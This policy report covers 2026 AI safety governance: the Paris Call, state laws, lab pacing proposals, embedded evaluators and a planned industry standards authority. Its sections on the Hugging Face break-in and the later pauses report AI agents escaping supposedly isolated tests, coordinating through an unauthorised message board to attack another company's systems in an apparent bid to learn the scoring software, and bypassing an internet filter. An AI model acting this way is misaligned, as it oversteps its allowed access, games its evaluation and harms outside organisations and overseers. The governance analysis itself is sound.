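On 9 November 2026, President Emmanuel Macron hosted about 50 political leaders, AI executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The published lists of signatories differ. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society groups, including SaferAI, which had given the companies' frameworks low scores. A day later, the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) added Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but left out one of the ten companies, Sakana AI of Japan. The call is still open to new signatures.

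The nine companies on both lists are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, still took part in the discussions, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Only Anthropic and OpenAI signed all four pledges:

| Company | White House 2023 | Seoul 2024 | White House 2026 | Paris 2026 |
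|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Google | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Meta | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Microsoft | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| xAI | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Mistral | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Z.ai | No | Yes | No | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek | No | No | No | No |

Different companies signed different pledges, which makes the pledges less useful against race dynamics. A lab that signs one can't assume that all its rivals have made the same promise, such as Google in the case of the Paris pledge or Microsoft in the case of the accord.

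The Paris call covers more ground than the accord. Governments, researchers and developers promised to create a common framework for evaluating the most advanced models, and to publish the non-sensitive results in a standard format that allows comparisons. This would help with Wang and colleagues' main problem, finding out what companies had done. Developers also promised to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build ways to shut models down, even during training and internal use. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers.

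Many of the promises have generous exceptions. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in a manner "consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing them is its existing practice. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a company's control, so it doesn't apply to copies of an open model that other people have downloaded. Users can also remove an open model's tendency to refuse dangerous requests, a technique called abliteration, but developers promised only to acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it. The signatories saw value in "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing information about serious incidents, although six labs had signed an agreement of that kind more than a year earlier.

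In the call, companies promised to comply strictly with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have set or recognised, under those authorities' oversight. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are American, and the US government neither signed the call nor has binding federal safety standards for such models. BetaKit noted that it wasn't clear how anyone would enforce the commitments.

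Even governments that want to check whether companies keep their pledges may not be able to. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) used public information to assess how well 24 countries were prepared for the risks of advanced AI. Most did fairly well on setting up institutions and worse on testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30 percent (at most seven countries) had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses.

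The wording changed slightly during the day. Canada's version names transparency, incident reporting and risk management as areas that need immediate results. The French president's office's version, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), adds verification, as does the Dutch version. None of the three sets a shared limit on risk beyond which every company would have to stop. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the call lacked teeth. In Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*, Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, did not object to anything in the text but thought it would fail without regulators to follow it up, "because it hasn't worked before".

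### From pledge to law

California, New York and the European Union have each turned part of these pledges into law, starting with the safety framework, the main promise made in Seoul.

California's SB-53 law requires large developers of frontier models to publish a framework that also covers models they use only internally. A company that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and has similar requirements, including a duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The EU's AI Act places legal obligations on developers of general-purpose models that could cause large-scale harm. These developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the AI Office a framework that meets certain criteria.

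The laws differ from the pledges mainly in who has to comply and what happens if they don't:

| | Seoul commitments | California's SB-53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must have a framework | Companies that chose to sign | All large frontier developers | Developers that use the code to show compliance |
| Who decides what it contains | The company | Mostly the company | The company, within set criteria |
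| Who receives it | The public | The public | The AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation | Penalties under the AI Act |

These laws could be a sign that the pledges worked. Lawmakers found it easier to require a document that a dozen companies had already written than to invent a new kind of rule, and those companies could hardly claim that writing one was impossible. The 2023 signatories had always presented their pledge as temporary, lasting only until laws covered the same subjects. The signatories of the 2026 accord likewise wrote that it may make sense to turn their four layers into law.

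Voluntary safety frameworks fell short, which gave lawmakers more reason to require them. At least four of the companies that signed the Seoul commitments had not published a framework by late 2025, and some of those that did had since weakened theirs. Legal deadlines also seem to prompt companies to act, since five updated their frameworks as such deadlines approached. However, the Seoul deadline had a similar effect in February 2025, so a fixed date may matter as much as a legal requirement.

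The pledges were probably more useful as first drafts for legislation than as restraints on companies. They gave lawmakers a format and some common vocabulary, but they didn't hold companies to a promise once keeping it became a burden.

Laws based on the pledges also have some of the same weaknesses. Fining companies for breaking their own frameworks gives them a reason to promise less. A lab that commits to six weeks of testing before every release breaks its framework if it stops after five, but it could probably stop after one without being fined if it had committed only to testing "as appropriate." Stelling and colleagues note that it remains legally unclear what counts as a violation in California.

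Californian officials now seem to want the state to write more of the rules. On 18 November 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations from a group of experts that included Gillian Hadfield, who co-wrote the 2019 paper on why labs struggle to cooperate. According to Random Lengths News, the group proposed that the state set baseline standards for all AI companies, require independent testing throughout training and deployment, and have the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The proposals are versions of promises in the accord and the Paris call that the state could enforce.

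The recommendations aren't law yet, but the state has passed two related bills. SB 813 creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405 sets up a public registry of AI auditors with standards for their independence. The companies that signed the accord have to choose auditors without any comparable federal standard.

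## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development together

None of the four pledges to governments included a joint slowdown. By autumn 2026 several lab heads supported one under the name "pacing", meaning slowing or timing the development of the strongest models so that safety work can keep up. The idea that one lab might hold back because of another's progress is older than these proposals.

### Stepping aside and pausing together

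OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years.

Such a promise could make a race much safer. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the leading team can be only as cautious as its lead allows, so it can be more cautious if the runner-up withdraws. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival counted as safety-conscious, and a company that wants to keep competing can easily find fault with its rivals.

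It is unclear whether the promise still stands. The charter containing it was still on OpenAI's website in August 2026. But when Altman (2026) set out the company's current principles that April, in *Our principles*, he didn't mention the promise. He expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" on serious safety problems before going further, but he named no trigger and didn't offer to step aside. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI had dropped the promise. Altman also wrote that OpenAI would be open about how and why its principles change, but didn't explain the omission. OpenAI doesn't appear to have formally withdrawn the promise or ever acted on it, so a rival would be unwise to rely on it.

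Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of GovAI proposed a more general scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers test their frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. Researchers analyse the capability, and developers put safeguards in place.
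5. Developers resume the paused work only when they meet agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose one lab finds that its new model can guide a novice through making a dangerous virus. If it alone stops to fix this, it falls behind the other labs. Under the scheme, the others stop comparable work too, so the lab that reports the danger loses much less.

The scheme is weakest at its first step, testing, because a lab that expects a failed test to halt its own work has a reason not to test thoroughly. Alaga and Schuett described four versions of the scheme, and the stricter ones handle this problem better. Labs could pause voluntarily under public pressure, they could sign an agreement to pause, one auditor could test every lab's models, or the law could require both the tests and the pause. Alaga and Schuett thought antitrust law was one of the main obstacles.

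### The Hugging Face break-in and the employees' letter

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to work in isolation. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The attack's main aim seems to have been to find out how the test's scoring software worked.

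Most of the promises labs had made until then concerned what they do before releasing a model. Those promises wouldn't have helped here, because the agents did the damage while OpenAI was still testing them. The break-in was therefore an argument for more care during development.

On 28 July, employees of the leading labs published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", with 1,134 signatures. OpenAI had disclosed the escape about a week earlier, according to 6abc's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Amodei and two other Anthropic co-founders, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, among the signatories. OpenAI's chief scientist and vice-presidents at Meta and Google also signed. The number of signatures soon reached 1,224, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter as companies.

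The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI research that AI systems increasingly do themselves. They wrote that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). Unlike the 2023 pause letter, this one set no minimum period and didn't ask any lab to stop, so an executive could sign it without changing their lab's work.

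That probably helps explain the wide support. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). The signatories also acknowledged that no lab could realistically slow down alone.

Two labs nevertheless paused some of their work that summer. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for success, on models it was preparing for release. It also held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic had a similar problem, since Claude models had got out of supposedly sealed tests and into outside organisations' systems. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for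 several weeks. Both companies were repairing their own safeguards, and neither pause appears to have depended on what the other company did.

### Amodei's three steps and who endorsed them

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued for two reasons that labs must improve their models more slowly. First, he wrote that recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors, had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, he cited the Hugging Face break-in and feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He gave no calculation for this estimate.

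Amodei thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about deception or loss of control from them. Today's models show these problems, so he expected researchers to make good use of "even an extra year or two". He proposed three steps, which labs and governments needn't take strictly in order:

1. *Embedded evaluators*: each lab gives a team of outsiders lasting access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
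2. *Democratic coordination*: labs in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes agreement difficult.
3. *Global coordination*: democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

The first step matters most for cooperation because, in the repeated game described earlier, restraint benefits the labs only if each can see when the other rushes. An evaluator inside a lab could confirm that a training run had stopped without revealing how the model works.

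Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Musk and Hassabis also expressed support, but Musk added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. This is a different proposal, because withholding a model from customers doesn't limit self-improvement inside a lab, and it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

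| Lab | What its head endorsed in September | What the lab had done by early December |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three steps | Gave METR employee-like access and postponed a training run |
| OpenAI | Pacing and embedded evaluators | Paused training in September and agreed to short assessments by four outside organisations |
| Google DeepMind | Amodei's proposal in general | No publicly known pause or embedded evaluator |
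| xAI | Amodei's proposal, but without expecting slower research | No publicly known pause or embedded evaluator |

### What the embedded evaluators can see

Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators objected to such arrangements in an open letter, arguing that an embedded evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab it assesses.

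METR's role is closer to what Amodei had promised. Six of its staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material.

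Other evaluators get less information and less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic plans a middle tier of evaluators who would receive more information and could publish without approval, subject to redactions.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, sets out the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

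| Evaluator | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI may redact confidential evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run in the first phase, a narrower scope than METR had proposed |
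| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own tests of its models' behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors can use material that outsiders seldom see, including unreleased models and, in some cases, records of how models behaved in training. But Mowshowitz points out that they have less access than employees. The projects are short, the assessors can't read OpenAI's internal messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices, which was the main purpose of the evaluators in Amodei's plan.

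OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House accord and didn't mention Altman's promise. Three safety researchers it had recently dismissed called this a retreat. One of them, Mikita Balesni, a lead author of the 2025 paper on readable reasoning, had seen outside auditors negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in access. The three aren't neutral, but the published terms support their complaint.

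### Two more pauses, neither tied to a rival

OpenAI paused again in September, this time stopping training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. On 20 September, an agent in a training run had bypassed an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot, according to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI later said the pause had a "real competitive cost". It also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

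On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. Pretraining is the long and expensive first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that no security incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

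Anthropic had by then moved dozens of engineers from improving its models' capabilities to safety, security and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). It also continued smaller-scale research, which Amodei acknowledged would make up for some of the lost time.

Outsiders can't easily confirm any of this. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough. METR might have enough access to check, but there is no public sign that it has done so. The best evidence is that Anthropic told investors it had delayed pretraining by "more than a month" in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal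 risk, so Anthropic very likely did postpone something, even if it is the only source for the exact dates.

Neither lab slowed down on the condition that another lab would too. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic offered in June a slowdown that would apply only if every rival joined, but there is no sign that it took effect. The closest the labs came to an exchange was Altman's promise to match Anthropic on evaluators, which committed OpenAI to openness but not to a slower pace. There is no public evidence that Anthropic's autumn delay led a rival to delay as well.

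### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Both labs also proposed rules for all labs. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei asked for legislation on risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), the speed limit would require a lab that trains a model that advances the frontier to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to develop more capable ones, and a regulator could extend the wait. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, with an exemption for safety research.

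If a lab finished such a model every 120 days, a 14-day wait would keep the newest model out of capability research for about 12 percent of the time, and a 60- to 90-day wait would do so for 50 to 75 percent. The lab could still use the previous model during the wait, so progress would slow by less than these percentages. The lab would also have to decide which research counts as safety work, since many projects, such as making agents more reliable, could count as either safety or capability research.

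OpenAI's proposal, published the same day, would limit how capable models may become, not how soon a lab may use them. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. To measure progress, OpenAI suggested combining other tests with perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better).

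Perplexity takes little compute to measure and can be compared over time. But it only indirectly indicates how dangerous a model is, because reinforcement learning can teach a model to hack without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI has decided to publish its perplexity figures, although they are commercially sensitive. Such openness makes labs more careful in some of the AI race models discussed earlier, but not in others.

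### Objections from other companies, critics and governments

Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry didn't need a common slowdown, and pointed out that his company had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, 2026). An agreement adds little if every company holds back its models until they are ready, but a company with a rival close behind has a strong incentive to decide that its model is ready.

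Jensen Huang of Nvidia criticised Amodei's general outlook in June 2025, well before the essay. According to Fortune, he accused Amodei of believing that AI is so dangerous that only Anthropic should build it, and argued that developers make AI safe by working in the open. Nvidia sells the chips that labs use for training, so it would probably lose sales in a slowdown. Openness helps people find faults, but a model whose weights are public can't be withdrawn once someone finds a serious one.

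Other critics distrusted the people who would set the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous but asked whether the industry should police itself. He noted that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei, its chief executive, called for everyone to slow down. Amodei's second essay partly answers this. In it he wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution" and asked for laws. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, then objected that Amodei said nothing about keeping regulators in check. He also expected established labs to write the rules in ways that keep newcomers out.

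President Trump rejected a slowdown, arguing that "whoever wins AI wins", according to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. His objection reflects the worry that China would overtake the United States while American labs waited, which Amodei shares. Amodei called a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He proposes slowing China too, by restricting its access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, protecting models from theft and stopping unauthorised distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He thinks the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz considers the lead larger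 than Amodei does.

These measures make the third step harder, though. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A government that sees pacing as a way to keep it behind has little reason to join. The United States and China have at least agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is useful to both countries regardless of which is ahead.

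Mowshowitz also wanted Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included all relevant parties. In January Amodei had agreed with Hassabis about a pause by every competitor, but doubted that anyone could enforce it. His November essay is harder to interpret because he also argues against a pause by citing AI's great benefits and his belief that labs can build it safely. If those reasons alone are enough, even a perfectly enforced pause would be a mistake.

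### How much time a lone pause can buy

In a hypothetical case, Lab A builds a model with a dangerous capability in week 20, Lab B builds one with the same capability in week 32, and neither changes its plans in response to the other.

| Who pauses | First lab to build the model | Week | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | A | 20 | None |
| A, for 6 weeks | A | 26 | 6 weeks |
| A, for 20 weeks | B | 32 | 12 weeks |
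| B, for 6 weeks | A | 20 | None |
| Both, for 20 weeks | A | 40 | 20 weeks |

If the leading lab pauses alone, it delays frontier development by at most the length of its lead. After that, a lab that may be less careful takes the lead. A pause by a lab that is already behind causes no delay.

Amodei's figures show why he wants more than voluntary restraint. He wrote that the leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, so none of them can delay the frontier by more than that on its own. He also put the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker. Even if every American lab paused together, Chinese labs would usually catch up within about that time. The extra year or two he hopes for would therefore usually require either Chinese cooperation or export controls that widen the gap.

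The real effect could be larger or smaller than in the table. Rivals may slow down a little when the leader does, as they do in Gan's model, and followers that learn from the leader's models would have less to copy. But rivals may also see a chance to overtake. Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker, so customers had new models to choose from during Anthropic's delay. Google must have started work on them before the delay became known, so the releases aren't evidence that it tried to exploit the delay.

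A company that pauses alone also uses up the lead that would let it be cautious later. If Anthropic was three months ahead, a six-week delay would use up nearly half of that lead. Amodei has said that the company probably lost a large part of a lead of several months by holding back an earlier model, Mythos, from February to June 2026.

A lab can still do a lot of good by pausing alone when the danger comes from its own models. OpenAI didn't need anyone else's agreement to keep its agents away from Hugging Face. Anthropic's security work could also help people outside the company, because a thief who stole the weights of its next model would catch up at once.

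## The planned industry standards authority and its models in other industries

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an organisation, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA), to set common safety standards for the most advanced AI models. It would be a self-regulatory organisation, a body that an industry runs and funds to set rules for its members and check that they follow them. Under Amodei's plan for pacing, labs in democratic countries would agree on common standards, which SAFA could write. Stockbrokers, nuclear plant operators and chemical companies have all tried to regulate themselves, with very different results.

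### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026 Hassabis, in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, proposed that the United States set up a standards body for AI. His main model was the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which polices American brokerage firms. The body would deal with a new model roughly as follows:

1. It sets thresholds on a group of benchmarks. A model that passes them counts as a frontier model, wherever it comes from and whether it is open or closed.
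2. The developer lets the body review the model up to 30 days before release. At first this is voluntary.
3. The body tests the model for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception. Federal agencies and national laboratories help where national security is at stake.
4. Once the tests have proved reliable, a frontier model has to pass them before its developer can release it in the United States.
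5. If someone finds a critical flaw after release, the developer and the body work on it together.

The labs would help write the early tests. Later the body would develop its own and keep them secret, because a lab that knows the questions can train a model to pass without making it safer. Hassabis also wanted the body to be able to coordinate a slowdown among the leading labs if the situation became serious enough.

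Labs would have to do little in the voluntary stage. "Up to 30 days" is a maximum, so a company that handed over its model three days before launch would comply. Hassabis hoped labs would take part for the prestige of having a model that needs testing. According to TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world*, independent experts would hold a majority on the board, alongside people from industry, government and the open-source community. The industry would provide most of the money.

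The heads of Microsoft and OpenAI welcomed the proposal, and Elon Musk called it "a thoughtful framework overall". Amodei wanted a stronger design, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compares to the Federal Aviation Administration because it would be a government agency with the power, from the agency's first day, to block a model's release. Yoshua Bengio accepted the practical case for starting with voluntary tests but asked for a precise timetable for making them compulsory and for independent audits of whether companies met the standards.

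### How the government-backed version stalled

Hassabis wanted the body to be running before the end of the year, and the Trump administration took up the idea. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop a version. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees FINRA, would have overseen the AI body too. Officials circulated a draft executive order, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) noted that progress had reportedly stopped by 28 August.

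Mark Zuckerberg, Jensen Huang and Musk had each spoken to Trump against the plan, according to Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, which reprints a Wall Street Journal article based on unnamed sources. They worried about who would run the body and thought it might concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. If the account is right, Musk had changed his mind within weeks of praising the framework. Vice-President JD Vance said that companies begging for regulation felt like "a bit of a Trojan horse".

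Even with Trump's support, the tests might have stayed voluntary. In June he had signed an order under which government agencies review the cyber abilities of advanced models. According to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026), the order explicitly avoids authorising any compulsory licensing or approval before release. FINRA's powers come from acts of Congress, and a body that could keep AI models off the American market would probably need a law too.

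The White House told Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to find agreement within the industry before the government got involved. The three labs had begun discussing a standards body before Amodei called for common standards on 12 September, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The lobbying against the government's version therefore left these labs to design the body themselves, with no agency overseeing them, even though they were the companies Zuckerberg, Huang and Musk were worried about.

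### What the labs are planning

SAFA had apparently not opened by early December 2026, and Google, OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have announced a launch. The Information reported on 24 September, in *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*, that the companies hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027. Some news aggregators have described it as already launched, which the original report doesn't support. Stan (2026) also described it as a plan in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, and noted that her publication had not independently verified The Information's report.

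OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*. Details of its name, functions and candidates for its top jobs all come from unnamed people who spoke to The Information, and may change.

Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog* lists four functions. The examples here are hypothetical:

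| Reported function | What it could mean in practice |
|---|---|
| Support outside organisations that test models before release | Every lab gives testers the same minimum time and access |
| Set guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents | Labs agree whether an AI agent that gets out of a test but does no damage counts as an incident |
| Define how the labs' voluntary commitments should work | A promise of "external testing" can no longer mean two days with a finished product |
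| Set qualifications for auditors | An auditor can't earn most of its income from the lab it checks |

The third function could address the vague wording of the labs' earlier pledges. A definition would make a broken pledge easier to recognise, but someone would still have to look for broken pledges and act on them, and it isn't clear that SAFA would do either.

SAFA probably won't be able to approve auditors in time for the first round of audits, because the White House accord requires Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to hire external auditors by 31 December. Other bodies may also set rules for auditors, as California is doing with its registry. GAAIA, a bill in Congress, would require the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to license auditors and would require frontier developers to hire one, according to Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*. Those auditors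 would judge whether a company's precautions are adequate as well as whether it follows its own framework, but the company apparently wouldn't have to take their advice.

### Members, money and the government's testers

The labs haven't decided who can or must join SAFA. According to 李's Chinese summary of The Information's report, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need assessment. Meta and many developers of open models would probably fall outside the first round but could come under the standards if their models became capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that SAFA will make it harder for competitors, especially developers of open models, to enter the market. The head of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, has accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel".

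Any American standard would be hard to apply to Chinese labs. Hassabis wanted to test frontier models from every country, which could work if models had to pass before they could be sold in the United States. Without a law, SAFA couldn't keep an untested Chinese model away from American customers. Even a law wouldn't cover a model that a foreign government builds for its own military.

It is also unclear how independent SAFA would be of the companies that pay for it. The working group has considered officials from the Trump and Biden administrations for chief executive, and the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice for chair. The reported candidates for scientific adviser know the subject well but have close ties to the labs. Paul Christiano, one of the 2015 grantees, sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and advises CAISI. Beth Barnes runs METR, which assesses OpenAI and Anthropic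 and might need SAFA's approval as an auditor. According to 李, the group had not yet formally approached some of the candidates.

The working group disagrees about whether SAFA should test models itself. CAISI already does so, but some members think it has too few resources to test frontier models thoroughly. The administration replaced its first choice for CAISI director because he had worked for Anthropic, and the next director resigned in July after about three months, according to Kahn. Under Trump's June order, the National Security Agency decides which models have advanced enough cyber abilities to need special attention. More testers could catch more faults, but a lab with a bad result from one could point to a better result from another.

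Nobody has said publicly what would happen to a member that broke SAFA's rules. Experience in the three industries that have already tried self-regulation suggests that these consequences matter a great deal.

### FINRA: compulsory membership and a regulator above

FINRA has had its present name since 2007, but the law behind it dates from 1938. Nearly every firm that sells securities to the American public must join and remain a member. FINRA's examiners inspect these firms, and it can fine or suspend them and ban individual brokers from the industry. The SEC approves FINRA's rules, reviews its penalties on appeal and can change the rules itself.

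Critics still accuse FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it, as Senator Elizabeth Warren has done repeatedly. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, thinks its fines are too low and that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to obey the rules. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labeled no firms high-risk in the first year it had the power to do so, although SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, because it advises firms involved in securities lawsuits, but Bennett's criticism is harder to dismiss because he oversaw the fines himself.

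AI labs could make the same calculation with much larger sums. Suppose a lab earns an extra $300 million by skipping a 30-day review, and SAFA catches half of all such breaches. A fine would have to exceed $600 million to make skipping the review unprofitable on average.

*The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (2019), by the economists Mark Egan, Gregor Matvos and Amit Seru, also used FINRA's public records to measure misconduct among financial advisers in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7 percent had a record of misconduct, and these advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to offend again. About half of those who committed misconduct lost their jobs, but 44 percent of them found new work in the industry within a year. This doesn't show whether FINRA reduces misconduct, because there is no similar group of unregulated American brokers for comparison. But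 the economists could see where discipline was failing because FINRA's records are public, unlike those of the Frontier Model Forum.

### INPO: inspection by people who know the work

American nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, a few months after the accident at Three Mile Island. The accident had damaged the reputation of every nuclear company, including the careful ones. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about INPO *Hostages of Each Other* for this reason. In the payoff tables at the start of this report, a shared loss like this one turns a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt.

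INPO inspects each plant about every two years. Its staff and experienced people from other companies' plants spend about two weeks there watching operators at work, then rate the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The companies' chief executives learn each other's ratings at a yearly meeting, so those whose plants do badly have to face their peers. The public doesn't see the ratings, though the federal nuclear regulator has access to INPO's findings.

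A poor rating can also cost a company money. The companies jointly own an insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires its customers to belong to INPO and considers the ratings when it sets premiums. Federal law also gives each company a financial stake in the others' safety. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator has to contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.6 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

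Rees describes how this pressure worked at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania. In 1987 the federal regulator closed it after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little success. After the shutdown, INPO told the company's directors that their senior managers were the problem, and the chairman and president soon left. INPO's advice had far more effect once the regulator was keeping the reactors shut.

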